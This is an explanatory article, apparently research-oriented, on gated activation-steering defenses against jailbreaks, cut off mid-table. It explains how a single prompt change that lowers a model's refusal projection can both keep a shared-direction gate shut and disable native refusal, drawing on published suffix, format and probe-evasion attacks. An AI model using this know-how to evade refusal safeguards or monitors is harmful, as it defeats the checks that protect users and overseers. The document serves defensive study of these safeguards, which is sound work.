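# When One Activation Direction Both Triggers and Supplies Refusal Steering: Why Detection and Intervention Can Fail Together

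## What is an activation direction, and how does a gated refusal defense use it?

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior by adding a vector (a list of numbers) to the model's internal state while it runs, without changing its trained weights. One use is defending against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get answers the model would normally refuse to give. While the model processes a prompt, the defense compares the internal state with a stored vector typical of harmful requests. If they match, it adds a vector that makes the model refuse. In some designs, the stored and added vectors point in the same direction. This saves work, but the same change that lets a prompt avoid detection may also weaken the refusal.

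### Activations and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model, has 32 layers, and each list holds 4,096 numbers. An activation is the list at one layer and one token position, so a prompt of 20 tokens gives 20 activations at every layer.

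A layer adds to the activation it receives and does not overwrite it. The addition comes in two parts. An attention step brings in information from the current and earlier token positions, and then a small network called an MLP works on each position separately. With x for the activation at one position, the two steps are:

x′ = x + Attn(x and the activations at earlier positions)

x_next = x′ + MLP(x′)

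The residual stream is this running sum. A vector added at layer 12 stays in the sum at layers 13, 14 and onward unless a later layer cancels it, so one small addition can alter a whole answer.

Token position matters because the attention step cannot use later tokens, so an activation in the middle of a prompt contains nothing about the prompt's end. Chat software wraps each request in a template whose last few tokens come after the request and just before the answer. Much of the research on refusal uses activations from these closing tokens, where the whole request is available.

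### What it means for a concept to lie along a direction

One can picture a list of 4,096 numbers as an arrow in a space with 4,096 axes. Researchers have found that many concepts, such as sentiment, truth and topic, seem to correspond to directions in this space. When a concept is present in the text, activations extend further along its direction, and pushing an activation further along that direction makes the model behave as though the concept were present. Researchers don't yet know how generally this holds, but it holds well enough for refusal that people have built defenses on it.

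A direction d is a vector of length 1. Two formulas relate an activation h to it:

projection of h on d = h · d = h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + … + hₙdₙ

cosine similarity of h and d = (h · d) / (‖h‖ ‖d‖)

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The projection measures how far h extends along d. The cosine measures how closely h and d align, regardless of length, from 1 (same direction) through 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (opposite directions).

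Suppose activations had only two entries and d were (0.6, 0.8). The activation (4, 3) has the projection 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.8. Its length is 5, so its cosine with d is 4.8 / 5 = 0.96. The activation (4, −3) has the same length but is perpendicular to d, so its projection is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. Doubling the first activation to (8, 6) doubles the projection to 9.6 and leaves the cosine at 0.96. A defense could therefore treat (4, 3) and (8, 6) differently if its threshold is on the projection, but not if it is on the cosine.

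Researchers usually find a direction by taking the difference of means. They run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, record the activation at the same layer and position for each request, average the activations within each set, and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. If the harmful average were (5, 5) and the harmless average (2, 1), the difference would be (3, 4), and dividing by its length of 5 would give the direction (0.6, 0.8) used above. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) instead uses principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the pooled examples vary most. This direction roughly matches the difference of means only if the contrast between the two sets is the main source of variation.

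### One refusal direction, and then several

Most of this work began with a finding by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between the mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions at every layer and every closing template token. They then kept the one vector that best controlled refusal on a separate validation set.

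They then tested the effects of removing and adding the refusal direction. To remove it, they set the projection on it to zero at every layer and token position. The models had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard test set, but after the removal they refused far fewer and produced unsafe answers. On a second test set, HarmBench, the share of requests that obtained a harmful answer rose from 7.0% to 79.2% for Qwen 7B and from 0.0% to 22.6% for Llama-2 7B. With the direction removed, Llama-2's share was 79.9% when they also left out its default system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation). To add the direction, they added the full difference-of-means vector to the activations at a single layer, and the models refused harmless instructions. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could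 be dangerous.

Removing one direction stopped most refusals, and adding it caused them. Later work doesn't support the stronger claim that refusal and this direction are the same thing.

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used optimization to search for refusal directions, adjusting a candidate vector until adding it induced refusal and removing it eliminated refusal. In every model they tested, they found cones of up to five dimensions. A cone is the set of all mixtures of several perpendicular directions, with no negative weights. Every direction inside such a cone controls refusal to some degree, though the weakest ones become less effective as the cone gains dimensions. Perpendicular directions can still interfere with each other. Removing one often weakened the other in later layers, because the layers mix what they receive.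 Even when they required that removing one direction leave the other's presence unchanged at every layer, they still found several refusal directions.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, extracted a refusal direction from each of 11 kinds of request, including hate speech, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. The cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, so they are related but distinct. Even so, adding any of them had almost the same effect. The test set was built so that Gemma 2 9B, without steering, refused half of the prompts that deserved refusal and half of the benign ones. Strong steering along any of the 11 directions raised those rates to 92–100% and 93–100%, respectively. The choice of direction mostly affected the style of the refusal.

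Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, tested how many directions it takes to both induce and suppress refusal reliably. For refusals that come from safety training, one was enough, and more added little. For refusals in general contexts, such as a model declining a physics question because its instructions say to refuse everything, even five were too few. They tested only two models, of 3 and 8 billion parameters, so the numbers may not carry over to larger ones. The finding that one direction can be enough does not necessarily conflict with the cones, because other directions may also work. Wang and colleagues found several distinct directions that worked about equally well.

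*Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) found that in a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, refusal depended on the written reasoning as well as on the activations. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) linked the concentration of refusal in few dimensions to training examples that nearly all open with the same words. In a model with 1 billion parameters, more varied openings were associated with refusals that were harder to remove through a single direction. The geometry may therefore depend partly on how developers write their training data.

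The single refusal direction is still useful for comparing steering vectors. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models with vectors for traits unrelated to refusal, such as sycophancy and openness. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer under attack. For one of their attacks, a vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in its effect on the success rate in five of the six models. The smallest model showed no such relation.

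### From steering every prompt to steering some

Adding a vector that causes refusal to a model's activations on every prompt, whether harmful or not, can make the model refuse harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. In the two-number example, adding (3, 4) to the harmless average (2, 1) gives (5, 5), which is the harmful average. The addition moves the activations for ordinary questions to where those for dangerous questions usually are, so the model refuses them.

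Lee and colleagues measured the effect of adding a refusal vector to every prompt. Without the vector, the small chat model Qwen 1.5 1.8B refused 45.8% of harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones. With it, the model refused 100% of harmful prompts and 96.4% of harmless ones, which made it safe but almost useless.

*AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen et al., 2025) divides the earlier remedies into two groups. Vector calibration refines the refusal vector, for instance by subtracting the part that causes false refusals, but still adds it to every prompt. Conditional steering keeps the vector unchanged and adds it only when the activation resembles those of harmful prompts. The gate is the rule for deciding whether the resemblance is close enough. Using a gated method called CAST, Lee and colleagues got Qwen 1.5 1.8B to refuse 90.7% of harmful prompts and only 2.2% of harmless ones. However, the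 gate misses some harmful prompts. In Hermes 2 Pro, switching from constant to gated steering reduced refusal of harmful prompts from 98.0% to 83.3% and refusal of harmless prompts from 91.8% to 2.4%.

A single formula covers these designs:

h′ = h + g(s(h)) · a · v

- h is the activation before the intervention and h′ the activation after it.
- s(h) is the score, usually the projection or cosine similarity of the activation with a condition vector c.
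- g is the gate, which turns the score into a number, commonly between 0 (add nothing) and 1 (add the full amount).
- a is the steering strength, which the designer sets in advance.
- v is the refusal vector.

In this example, c and v both equal (0.6, 0.8), the strength is 3, and the gate opens when the projection exceeds 4.5, halfway between the projections of the two averages. The activation (4, 3) has a projection of 4.8, so the gate opens and the defense adds 3v, giving (5.8, 5.4), with a projection of 7.8. The activation (4, −3) has a projection of 0, so it is unchanged. The formula is a simplification, because a defense can score one activation and change another. CAST, for example, scores the prompt once, at one layer, and if the gate opens, it adds the vector at other layers for every token of the answer.

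Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, distinguish a binary gate, which is either 0 or 1, from a continuous one, which scales the addition with the strength of the signal. Constant steering is the special case in which g is always 1. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) uses a binary gate that amplifies the refusal direction for the whole answer if the prompt reads as harmful and otherwise leaves the model's activations unchanged. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) uses a continuous gate. It subtracts an average neutral activation from the current one and projects the difference onto the refusal direction. If the projection is positive, the defense adds a vector of that size along the same direction. If it is negative, the defense adds nothing.

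The formula allows c and v to be the same vector. The graded defense just described uses the refusal direction for both, which makes it a shared-direction design. A separate-direction design takes the two vectors from different data, layers, token positions or subspaces.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

How well such a defense works depends on the kind of attack. A fixed attack takes no account of the defense. It may be a template published years earlier, like the two that Li and colleagues reused, or the output of an automated search against an undefended model. The tester replays it and counts successes. An adaptive attack uses knowledge of the defense to target its weak points. The natural adaptive attack on a gate is suppression, in which the prompt keeps its harmful request but lowers the score s(h) until the gate stays shut.

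A low success rate under fixed attacks is therefore weak evidence about adaptive ones, because nobody designed the fixed prompts to lower the score. There is some evidence that prompts can lower it. Wollschläger and colleagues ran an automated search for additions to harmful prompts that would reduce the presence of one chosen refusal direction in the activations. The search reduced it considerably, and the resulting prompts got past the model's refusal 36% of the time. The model had only its own trained refusal and no gate, but an attacker facing a gate on a known direction would need prompts that do much the same thing.

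## Why can one change to a prompt defeat both the detector and the refusal vector?

A gated defense is most useful when a jailbreak has stopped the model from refusing on its own. In a shared-direction design, those prompts are also the most likely to fail to trigger the gate, because the gate and the model's own refusal depend on the same projection.

Suppose a harmful prompt has a projection of 6 on the refusal direction and a benign prompt has a projection of 0. If the projection is above 3, the gate opens and the defense adds a refusal vector that raises the projection by 5. The model refuses if the projection after any steering is at least 4. These sharp cutoffs keep the arithmetic simple, but real models don't switch from answering to refusing at an exact number.

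Without an attack, the defense changes nothing a user would see. The harmful prompt opens the gate and ends at 6 + 5 = 11, but the model would have refused at 6 anyway. The benign prompt leaves the gate shut and gets an ordinary answer.

Now suppose an attacker changes the harmful prompt so that its projection drops by 2.5, to 3.5. Without steering, the model would answer, because 3.5 is below the refusal threshold of 4. But 3.5 is above the gate's threshold of 3, so the gate opens, steering raises the projection to 8.5, and the model refuses.

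If the projection instead drops by 4, it ends up at 2. This is too low for the model to refuse and too low to open the gate, so the defense doesn't add the refusal vector and the model answers. Adding the vector would still have worked, since 2 + 5 = 7, but the attack kept the gate closed.

Always-on steering would withstand this attack because it adds the vector regardless of the projection. But it would also raise the benign prompt to 0 + 5 = 5, so the model would refuse that too. Lee and colleagues measured this over-refusal when they steered every prompt. The defense therefore needs a gate to spare benign prompts, but an attacker can try to evade that gate.

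### Three things that can fail

In a gated defense, three things can fail:

- Native refusal is the refusal the model would give without any added vector. It fails in the example when the projection is below 4.
- The gate fails when it stays shut on a harmful prompt. In the example, this means a reading of 3 or lower.
- The added vector fails when the gate opens and the defense adds the vector, but the model answers anyway.

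They combine as follows:

harmful answer = native refusal fails AND (the gate fails OR the added vector fails)

In the example, the added vector fails only if the projection drops by more than 7, since 6 − 7 + 5 is still 4. In practice, it can also fail because the defense adds it in the wrong place. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* describes MARS, a defense for models that take images and video as well as text. On one test set, Gemma 3 4B refused to caption 18.2% of unsafe images without a defense and 43.3% with MARS, which steers at one chosen layer. When the researchers steered at every layer instead, with the gate still in place, the rate fell to 0.8%, apparently because the additions damaged the model's activations.

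If a prompt evades the gate, the steering is not applied, whichever direction the gate uses. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of an activation's entries and compares it with a threshold. The probe blocked prompts outright, so the defense had no refusal vector that could share the probe's direction. On Vicuna 7B, a model with weak safety training, the probe blocked 89% of plain harmful prompts. It blocked none of the prompts from an automated search that took the probe into account, because the search had moved their scores into the range of benign prompts. The attack success rate was 73% with the probe and 74% with no defense.

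A model can still refuse without steering, though. On Llama-2 7B, which has stronger safety training, the same kind of probe blocked only 49% of the attack prompts, yet nearly every response was a refusal.

When the detector and the refusal vector share a direction, evading the detector may be enough to avoid refusal. In the example, native refusal fails below 4 and the gate shuts at 3, so any prompt that shuts the gate has already disabled native refusal. If the suppression that removes native refusal goes a little further, it also shuts the gate that should have restored it. A coupled failure is this loss of both detection and intervention through one change to the input.

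The Vicuna result shows that detection and refusal can also fail together without a shared direction. The search ranked prompts that passed the probe ahead of those that didn't and, among those that passed, favored the ones most likely to make the model begin to comply. On a weakly trained model, the search succeeded at both. With a shared direction, a prompt that passed the probe would also make the model begin to comply.

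### The argument as premises

Written out in general form, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Native refusal depends on a high projection on the refusal direction.
2. A prompt can lower that projection and still get a useful answer to a harmful request.
3. The gate depends on the same projection.
4. When the gate is shut, the defense adds nothing.
5. Therefore, a large enough drop in the projection both ends native refusal and keeps the defense from restoring it.

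The main evidence that native refusal depends on the projection comes from Arditi and colleagues, who stopped most refusals by removing one direction. But in the later *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), removing the refusal direction cut the refusal rate on harmful prompts from 68% to 20%, a large drop that still left almost a third of the original rate. If the remaining refusals depend on something else in the model, an attack on this direction alone would not stop them, and the coupled failure would be incomplete. This is more plausible because Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of refusal directions.

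Good evidence from small models shows that prompts can lower the projection. Arditi and colleagues ran Qwen 1.8B on 128 harmful instructions in three versions: unchanged, with an adversarial suffix (a string of text that makes the model comply), and with a random suffix of the same length. At the last token of the prompt, the cosine similarity between the activation and the refusal direction was high for the unchanged instructions and stayed high with the random suffix. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to about the level of harmless instructions.

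The adversarial suffix suppressed the refusal direction partly by changing what the model's attention heads (the units that make up the attention step) drew on. The eight heads that contributed most to that direction normally drew on the harmful instruction, but with the suffix present they drew on the suffix instead. As a result, less information about the request reached the last token along the refusal direction. A gate that reads the same direction at that token would lose its signal for the same reason the model's own refusal did. This result comes from one suffix on one model, so it shows that this kind of suppression is possible, but not that every jailbreak works this way.

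A more recent result shows that changing a question's format can suppress refusal without an optimized attack. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) tested models on hazardous questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity in two formats with the same content. Questions that Llama 3.1 8B refused most of the time in the ordinary format had a cosine similarity of about 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction at layer 11. In the other format, the similarity was about 0.035 to 0.038, close to the 0.03 of benign prompts, and refusals almost disappeared. The model was then about as accurate on the questions it had usually refused as on those it had never refused, so an attacker could still get correct answers.

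These results are imperfect support for the argument. The exam-style questions started with a fairly low similarity, compared with about 0.34 for a reference set of harmful prompts, so they had less far to fall. On Qwen3 8B the pattern was weak and noisy. The refusal direction may also be only part of the explanation, since a fall in the projection alongside a fall in refusals doesn't prove that one caused the other. When Epifantsev and colleagues switched off ten attention heads that promoted the answer in Llama, the probability of a refusal's typical first word rose from under 1% to about 5%, which restored some of the refusal but not most of it.

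The designer chooses whether the gate depends on the same projection. In MARS it does, because the defense pushes along the refusal direction only when the projection on that direction is positive. The threshold is therefore zero, rather than 3 as in the example. The length of the push equals the distance from the current activation to the nearer of two average activations, one for refused prompts and one for accepted prompts.

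Other designs don't use the same direction for detection and steering, or do so only partly. Lee and colleagues derived their condition vector from harmful and harmless prompts, averaging over all the tokens of each prompt. They derived their refusal vector from harmless instructions followed by the opening words of a refusal or of a compliant answer. The gate in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* is a linear probe that differs from the steering direction. Vectors derived differently can still point in similar directions, so detection and steering can unintentionally share part of a direction.

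Even when the gate and native refusal share exactly the same direction, they depend on different values along it. A gate like that of MARS uses the projection at one layer, while refusal forms over many. In Llama 3.1 8B, Epifantsev and colleagues found that the probability of a refusal built up gradually from about layer 11. A prompt could have a high projection at the gate's layer and lose it in later layers. The gate would then open and the defense would help. The example leaves this out, so it makes the coupling look tighter than it would be in a real model.

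The premise that a shut gate adds nothing is true by definition, because a gate that added the full vector even when shut would be always-on steering.

### Replacing the shared gate with a separate one

Suppose the defense instead compares the activation with a condition vector along a harmfulness direction, which tracks whether the model represents a request as harmful. The harmful prompt has a projection of 6 on this direction too, and the gate still opens above 3. An attack that lowers only the refusal projection, by 4, leaves the harmfulness projection at 6, so the gate opens. The defense then adds the refusal vector, which raises the refusal projection from 2 to 7, and the model refuses.

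The table compares the two designs on a harmful prompt, where suppression means that the relevant projection drops by 4. The shared design uses the refusal direction for both its gate and its added vector.

| What the attack suppresses | Harmfulness projection | Refusal projection | Shared-direction design | Separate-direction design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6 | 6 | Gate opens, 6 + 5 = 11, refuses | Gate opens, 6 + 5 = 11, refuses |
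| Harmfulness only | 2 | 6 | Gate opens, 6 + 5 = 11, refuses | Gate shut, stays at 6, refuses natively |
| Refusal only | 6 | 2 | Gate shut, stays at 2, answers | Gate opens, 2 + 5 = 7, refuses |
| Both | 2 | 2 | Gate shut, stays at 2, answers | Gate shut, stays at 2, answers |

The designs differ in outcome only when an attack suppresses the refusal direction but not the harmfulness direction. An attack that suppresses only the harmfulness direction evades the separate gate, but the attacker gains nothing because the model's native refusal is intact. If an attack suppresses both, neither design helps, so the value of separation depends on how much harder it is to suppress two directions than one.

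The table also treats the two projections as independent, but they may interfere with each other, as the perpendicular refusal directions in the work of Wollschläger and colleagues often did. Suppose that lowering the refusal projection by 4 also lowered the harmfulness projection by 3. The separate gate would then stay shut because it would only be at its threshold, and the attacker would have defeated both the gate and the refusal vector without trying to lower the harmfulness projection.

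A separate gate isn't better against every attack, either. Suppose an attack lowers harmfulness by 3 and refusal by only 2.5. The separate gate stays shut, the refusal projection is 3.5, and the model answers. In the shared design, the gate also uses the refusal projection, and 3.5 is enough to open it. Steering then raises the projection to 8.5, and the model refuses. Separation gives the attacker another signal to suppress, but the defense then also depends on that signal being accurate.

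### What the shared gate still buys

With no defense, an attacker in the example needs to lower the refusal projection by more than 2 to get an answer. With the shared gate, the drop has to be at least 3. The gate therefore buys the gap between the two thresholds:

extra margin = (projection at which the model refuses) − (projection at which the gate opens) = 4 − 3 = 1

The strength of the added vector doesn't appear in this formula. The vector only has to lift a projection just above 3 to at least 4, so a contribution of 1 is enough. Raising the contribution from 5 to 50 would make the model refuse more firmly when the gate opens, but lowering the projection by 3 would still shut the gate. Strength does matter under always-on steering, or with a separate gate that stays open. The attacker then has to lower the projection by more than 7 if the vector contributes 5, and by more if the vector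 is stronger.

If the gate opened only above 4, it would add nothing, because the model would already refuse every prompt that opened it. A lower threshold widens the gap but catches more benign prompts. Lee and colleagues chose theirs by searching for the value that best separated harmful from harmless training prompts. That is a reasonable way to limit mistakes on ordinary traffic, but it doesn't measure how much suppression the gate can withstand.

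A gap of 1 offers little protection against someone who is trying to lower the projection, but it can matter a great deal for harmful prompts that weren't designed to lower it, because many of them may fall inside the gap. The MARS results are consistent with this. Without a defense, Qwen3-VL 8B refused to caption 14.2% of unsafe images. With MARS it refused 78.5%, and refusals of safe images rose only from 0.1% to 2.2%. Many of the unsafe images apparently had a positive projection on the refusal direction, enough to open the gate but not enough for the model to refuse by itself. MARS also raised refusal rates on image and video jailbreaks, but those came from fixed test sets, so they provide little evidence about attacks aimed at the gate.

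### The comparison with common-cause failure

In safety engineering, a common-cause failure occurs when a single cause disables several components that should back each other up. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps a database of such events in commercial nuclear power. It counts cases in which two or more components fail or have defects that would have made them fail when needed. The NRC has concluded from operating experience that these failures contribute significantly to the unavailability of safety systems, because they can defeat the systems' redundancy.

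Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the same reasoning to AI safety. Suppose there are ten protections, each with a 0.1 chance of failing, and harm occurs only if all ten fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of harm is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If the protections always fail together, the chance is 0.1, the same as with only one protection.

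A shared-direction defense lies between these extremes, and a formula that Alotaibi and Ahmed use shows where. If two protections fail on a given set of inputs at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, then

rate of joint failure = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose that in a batch of attacks, 40% lower the refusal projection by more than 2, which defeats native refusal, and 25% lower it by 3 or more, which also shuts the gate. If the two failures were independent, they would coincide on 0.4 × 0.25 = 10% of the attacks. But every attack that shuts the shared gate also defeats native refusal, so they coincide on 25%. Their correlation is about 0.71, the highest possible with these two failure rates. The gate still reduces successful attacks from 40% to 25%, but an independent gate with the same failure rate would reduce them to 10%.

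The comparison with reactors is imperfect because the common cause here is a person looking for a way in. Alotaibi and Ahmed credit Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and diversity in security*, with extending the analysis of shared failures to security. They also point to earlier work on combined classifiers, in which an attacker who targets a shared property can defeat the whole system with the effort needed to defeat one member. If an attacker learns that a drop of 3 is enough, they will keep searching for prompts that achieve it, and the 25% rate in the example will rise.

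It is also hard to tell from test results alone whether two protections share a weakness. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack three times against undefended Vicuna, and successes in one run had an average correlation of 0.62 with successes in another. No pair of their seven safeguards had failures that were measurably more correlated than that. Some harmful requests are easier to get answered whatever defenses are in place, and accounting for this removed 71% of the association between safeguards, excluding the strongest safeguard. So if a gate and native refusal fail on the same requests, the cause may be a shared direction or the easiness of those requests. To tell which, a tester would have to lower the refusal projection on the same request by different amounts and check whether the gate's reading falls with it.

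## Can a different rule on the same direction prevent the failure?

The gate in the worked example opens when the projection is high, so suppressing the projection closes it. A designer could reverse the rule and steer when the projection is low. Suppression would then no longer switch off the defense, but benign prompts also have low projections, so the model would start refusing them.

### The limit on any one-number test

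Let p be a prompt's projection on the refusal direction and f(p) the amount the defense adds along that direction. The rule f can take any form, but its only input is p. Suppose an attacker can change a harmful prompt so that its projection is q, a value that benign prompts often have.

1. The harmful prompt and a benign prompt at q give the rule the same input, so it adds the same amount, f(q), to both.
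2. Both prompts end at q + f(q).
3. If q + f(q) reaches the refusal threshold, the model refuses both. Otherwise it answers both.

Randomizing the rule doesn't help, because a rule that steers half the time at q also steers half of the benign prompts there. To stop the attacker, the defense has to make the model refuse the benign prompts whose projections the attacker can reach. If 80% of benign prompts have projections between −1 and 1, and the attacker can reach any value in that range, the model has to refuse that 80%.

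The third step relies on the example's assumption that refusal depends only on the final projection. A real model has other information about the request, so the same push might make it refuse a harmful prompt but still answer a benign one. This happens only partly. In *Constitutional adapters* (2026), the best strength for refusal steering still raised over-refusal by about 10 percentage points on XSTest, a set of safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones.

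*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found a worse tradeoff in Qwen2.5 1.5B under an attack that writes the opening of the model's answer. Adding a harm direction throughout the answer restored refusal on 71–83% of harmful prompts at best, but the model also refused 40–50% of benign ones. A monitor that only read the same representation caught every harmful prompt with no false alarms. Reading a direction can therefore be much more selective than steering along it, at least when the attack doesn't target the monitor.

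Weaker steering doesn't avoid the trade-off either. When Joad and colleagues raised the steering strength step by step, refusals of harmful and benign prompts rose together for all 11 of their directions, and the trade-off held across the whole range. The directions for safety refusals reached their maximum effect at lower strengths than those for tasks beyond the model's abilities.

### Steering high, steering low and steering by degrees

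Three rules are worth comparing. The first is the familiar gate, which adds 5 when the projection exceeds 3. The second is a floor, which raises any projection below a chosen value τ to exactly τ and leaves the others alone. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) gives a compact formula for it:

h′ = h + max(0, τ − p) v, which makes the new projection max(p, τ)

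The third is a graded rule, which adds more as the projection p falls, in this case 4 − p/2. The model still refuses when the projection is 4 or above, so the floor must be at least 4 to cause a refusal. The table gives the projection after steering and the outcome.

| Prompt | Projection before steering | Gate above 3 | Floor at 4 | Graded rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, unchanged | 6 | 11, refuses | 6, refuses | 7, refuses |
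| Harmful, suppressed | 2 | 2, answers | 4, refuses | 5, refuses |
| Harmful, suppressed to the benign level | 0 | 0, answers | 4, refuses | 4, refuses |
| Harmful, suppressed further | −2 | −2, answers | 4, refuses | 3, answers |
| Benign | 0 | 0, answers | 4, refuses | 4, refuses |

The floor rule works however far the attacker lowers the projection. The graded rule eventually fails because it adds only half a unit of extra steering for each unit of suppression. Both rules resist the attack that defeats the gate, but they also make the model refuse the benign prompt. Lowering the floor to 3 would let the model answer the benign prompt, but it would then answer the suppressed harmful prompts too.

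A floor does much less harm when benign activity is already above it. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a defense of this kind that reads and adds the same direction, though not the refusal direction. The axis runs from other characters a model can play toward its default persona as a helpful assistant. Jailbreaks that assign the model a persona push its activations away from the assistant end. When they fall below the floor, the defense adds enough of the direction to bring them back up to it.

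The researchers set the floor at the 25th percentile of projections from 912,000 responses, some from the default assistant and some from the model playing a character. This was close to the average for ordinary assistant answers, so those answers needed little correction. With the floor applied at several layers, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B gave nearly 60% fewer harmful responses to persona jailbreaks, without losing performance on four capability tests.

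Unlike on the assistant axis, ordinary prompts sit at the low end of the refusal direction, and attackers try to move harmful prompts toward that same end. Checking a single number also has limits on the assistant axis, because a harmful prompt that doesn't change the persona stays above the floor. Distance along the axis doesn't directly measure harm, either. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon role led to more harmful answers.

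### AdaSteer: a graded rule with a second reading

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, built a graded rule for refusal and added a second measurement to protect benign prompts. They started with two sets of harmful prompts, some that the model refused and some that it answered. The difference of means, refused minus answered, gave what they call the rejection direction. Because both sets are harmful, the difference should mostly reflect refusal. A prompt's position along it is

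r = (h − m) · d_R

where m is the average activation of the harmful prompts the model answered, and d_R is the rejection direction.

They then steered harmful prompts that the model had answered, using various strengths, and recorded how much each one needed before the model refused. The lower the position, the more steering it took, and the relationship was almost a straight line. They call this the Rejection Law. It gives the rule

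λ_r = w · r + b, limited to a range between two bounds

For Llama 3.1 8B, the slope w was −0.02, the intercept b was −1.2, and the bounds were 0.08 and 0.22. Jailbreaks from AutoDAN, an automated search that produces readable prompts, had an average position of −74.84. The formula gives −0.02 × (−74.84) − 1.2 ≈ 0.30, which the upper bound cuts to 0.22. Everyday instructions from the AlpacaEval test set had an average position of −50.96. The formula gives about −0.18, which the lower bound raises to 0.08.

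So every prompt, including benign ones, gets some of the refusal vector, and there is no gate an attacker could use to turn steering off. With these coefficients, the strength rises from its minimum to its maximum as the position falls from −64 to −71, which is more like a switch between weak and strong steering than a smooth scale. Steering doesn't increase below −71, so an attacker who could push the position low enough might still overcome the defense.

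On Llama, the rule benefits from the fact that six of the seven attacks had lower average positions (−64 to −75) than the benign test sets (−41 to −51). The exception was GCG, which searches for adversarial suffixes to append to a prompt and averaged about −26.

Qwen2.5 7B has no such arrangement, and the one-number limit appears in its measurements. GCG prompts had an average position of 132.65 and AlpacaEval instructions 132.85, and both received an average steering strength of 0.09. Another attack, which disguises requests with encodings, averaged 122.00, and OKTest, a set of safe questions containing alarming words, averaged 121.98. Both received 0.16. Individual prompts vary around these averages, but a rule based on this position alone can do almost nothing to distinguish the two groups in each pair.

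#### The harmfulness reading

For the second measurement, Zhao and colleagues compared benign and harmful prompts that the model had answered. They subtracted the harmful average from the benign one to get the harmfulness direction, which therefore points toward the benign set despite its name. Because the model answered both sets, the difference should reflect harmfulness more than refusal.

The Harmfulness Law holds that a prompt further toward the benign end needs more steering toward compliance. It was fitted to benign prompts that the model had wrongly refused, using the steering strength at which the model began to answer. The result is a second linear rule, which sets a compliance strength, λ_c. On Llama, the average λ_c ranged from 0.22 to 0.32 across the three benign test sets and from −0.11 to 0.10 across the seven attacks.

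The full intervention is

h′ = h + λ_r v_R + λ_c v_H

One might expect v_H to point along the harmfulness direction, but Zhao and colleagues keep only the part of that direction that lies along the rejection direction. So v_H equals k · v_R for some number k, and at any one layer the formula becomes

h′ = h + (λ_r + k λ_c) v_R

AdaSteer therefore reads two directions but steers only along the rejection direction. The harmfulness reading affects only how far the activation moves in that direction. If a positive λ_c doesn't make the model more compliant, Zhao and colleagues reverse the sign of v_H.

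The second reading can separate prompts that have similar values on the first. On Qwen, GCG prompts averaged 48.02 on the harmfulness direction and AlpacaEval instructions averaged 39.93, so their compliance strengths were −0.18 and 0.16. The harmfulness direction isn't sufficient by itself, because AIM, a role-play jailbreak, averaged 39.86 on it, almost the same as AlpacaEval. AIM was clearly lower than AlpacaEval on the rejection direction, however.

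When Zhao and colleagues left out the second vector, Llama blocked 91.6% of jailbreaks, compared with 91.9% with the complete method. But it answered only 74.4% of the safe prompts on XSTest and OKTest, down from 97.8%. The share fell from 91.1% to 79.6% on Qwen and by less than 3 percentage points on Gemma 2 9B. Gemma's answers also got worse. A judge preferred them to the unsteered model's answers 33% of the time, compared with 48% with the complete method.

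Against the seven attacks, the complete AdaSteer method raised the share of attack prompts blocked from 38% to 92% on Llama, from 41% to 92% on Qwen and from 30% to 86% on Gemma. In the same tests, Lee and colleagues' gated method, CAST, reached 63%, 42% and 34%. The attack methods all predate AdaSteer, so these results are little evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who targets its two readings. A harmful prompt that looked benign on the harmfulness direction would get a push toward compliance, which could cancel the refusal steering.

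### PatchBench and the cost to nearby benign prompts

Safe prompts that closely resemble a real jailbreak may be harder to spare than safe prompts from a general test set. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tested these close matches in *PatchBench*. For each model, they collected 50 harmful prompts that the model had answered and generated 29 variants of each. Nineteen variants keep the harmful request, with changes such as new wording, a translation or spelling mistakes. Five keep the prompt's structure but ask for something harmless, and five use its harmful words in an innocent question.

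They refitted AdaSteer to their own data and compared it with CAST and always-on steering. Each table cell gives the percentage of harmful prompts the model refused, then the percentage of benign variants it did not refuse.

| Model | No steering | AdaSteer | CAST | Always-on steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
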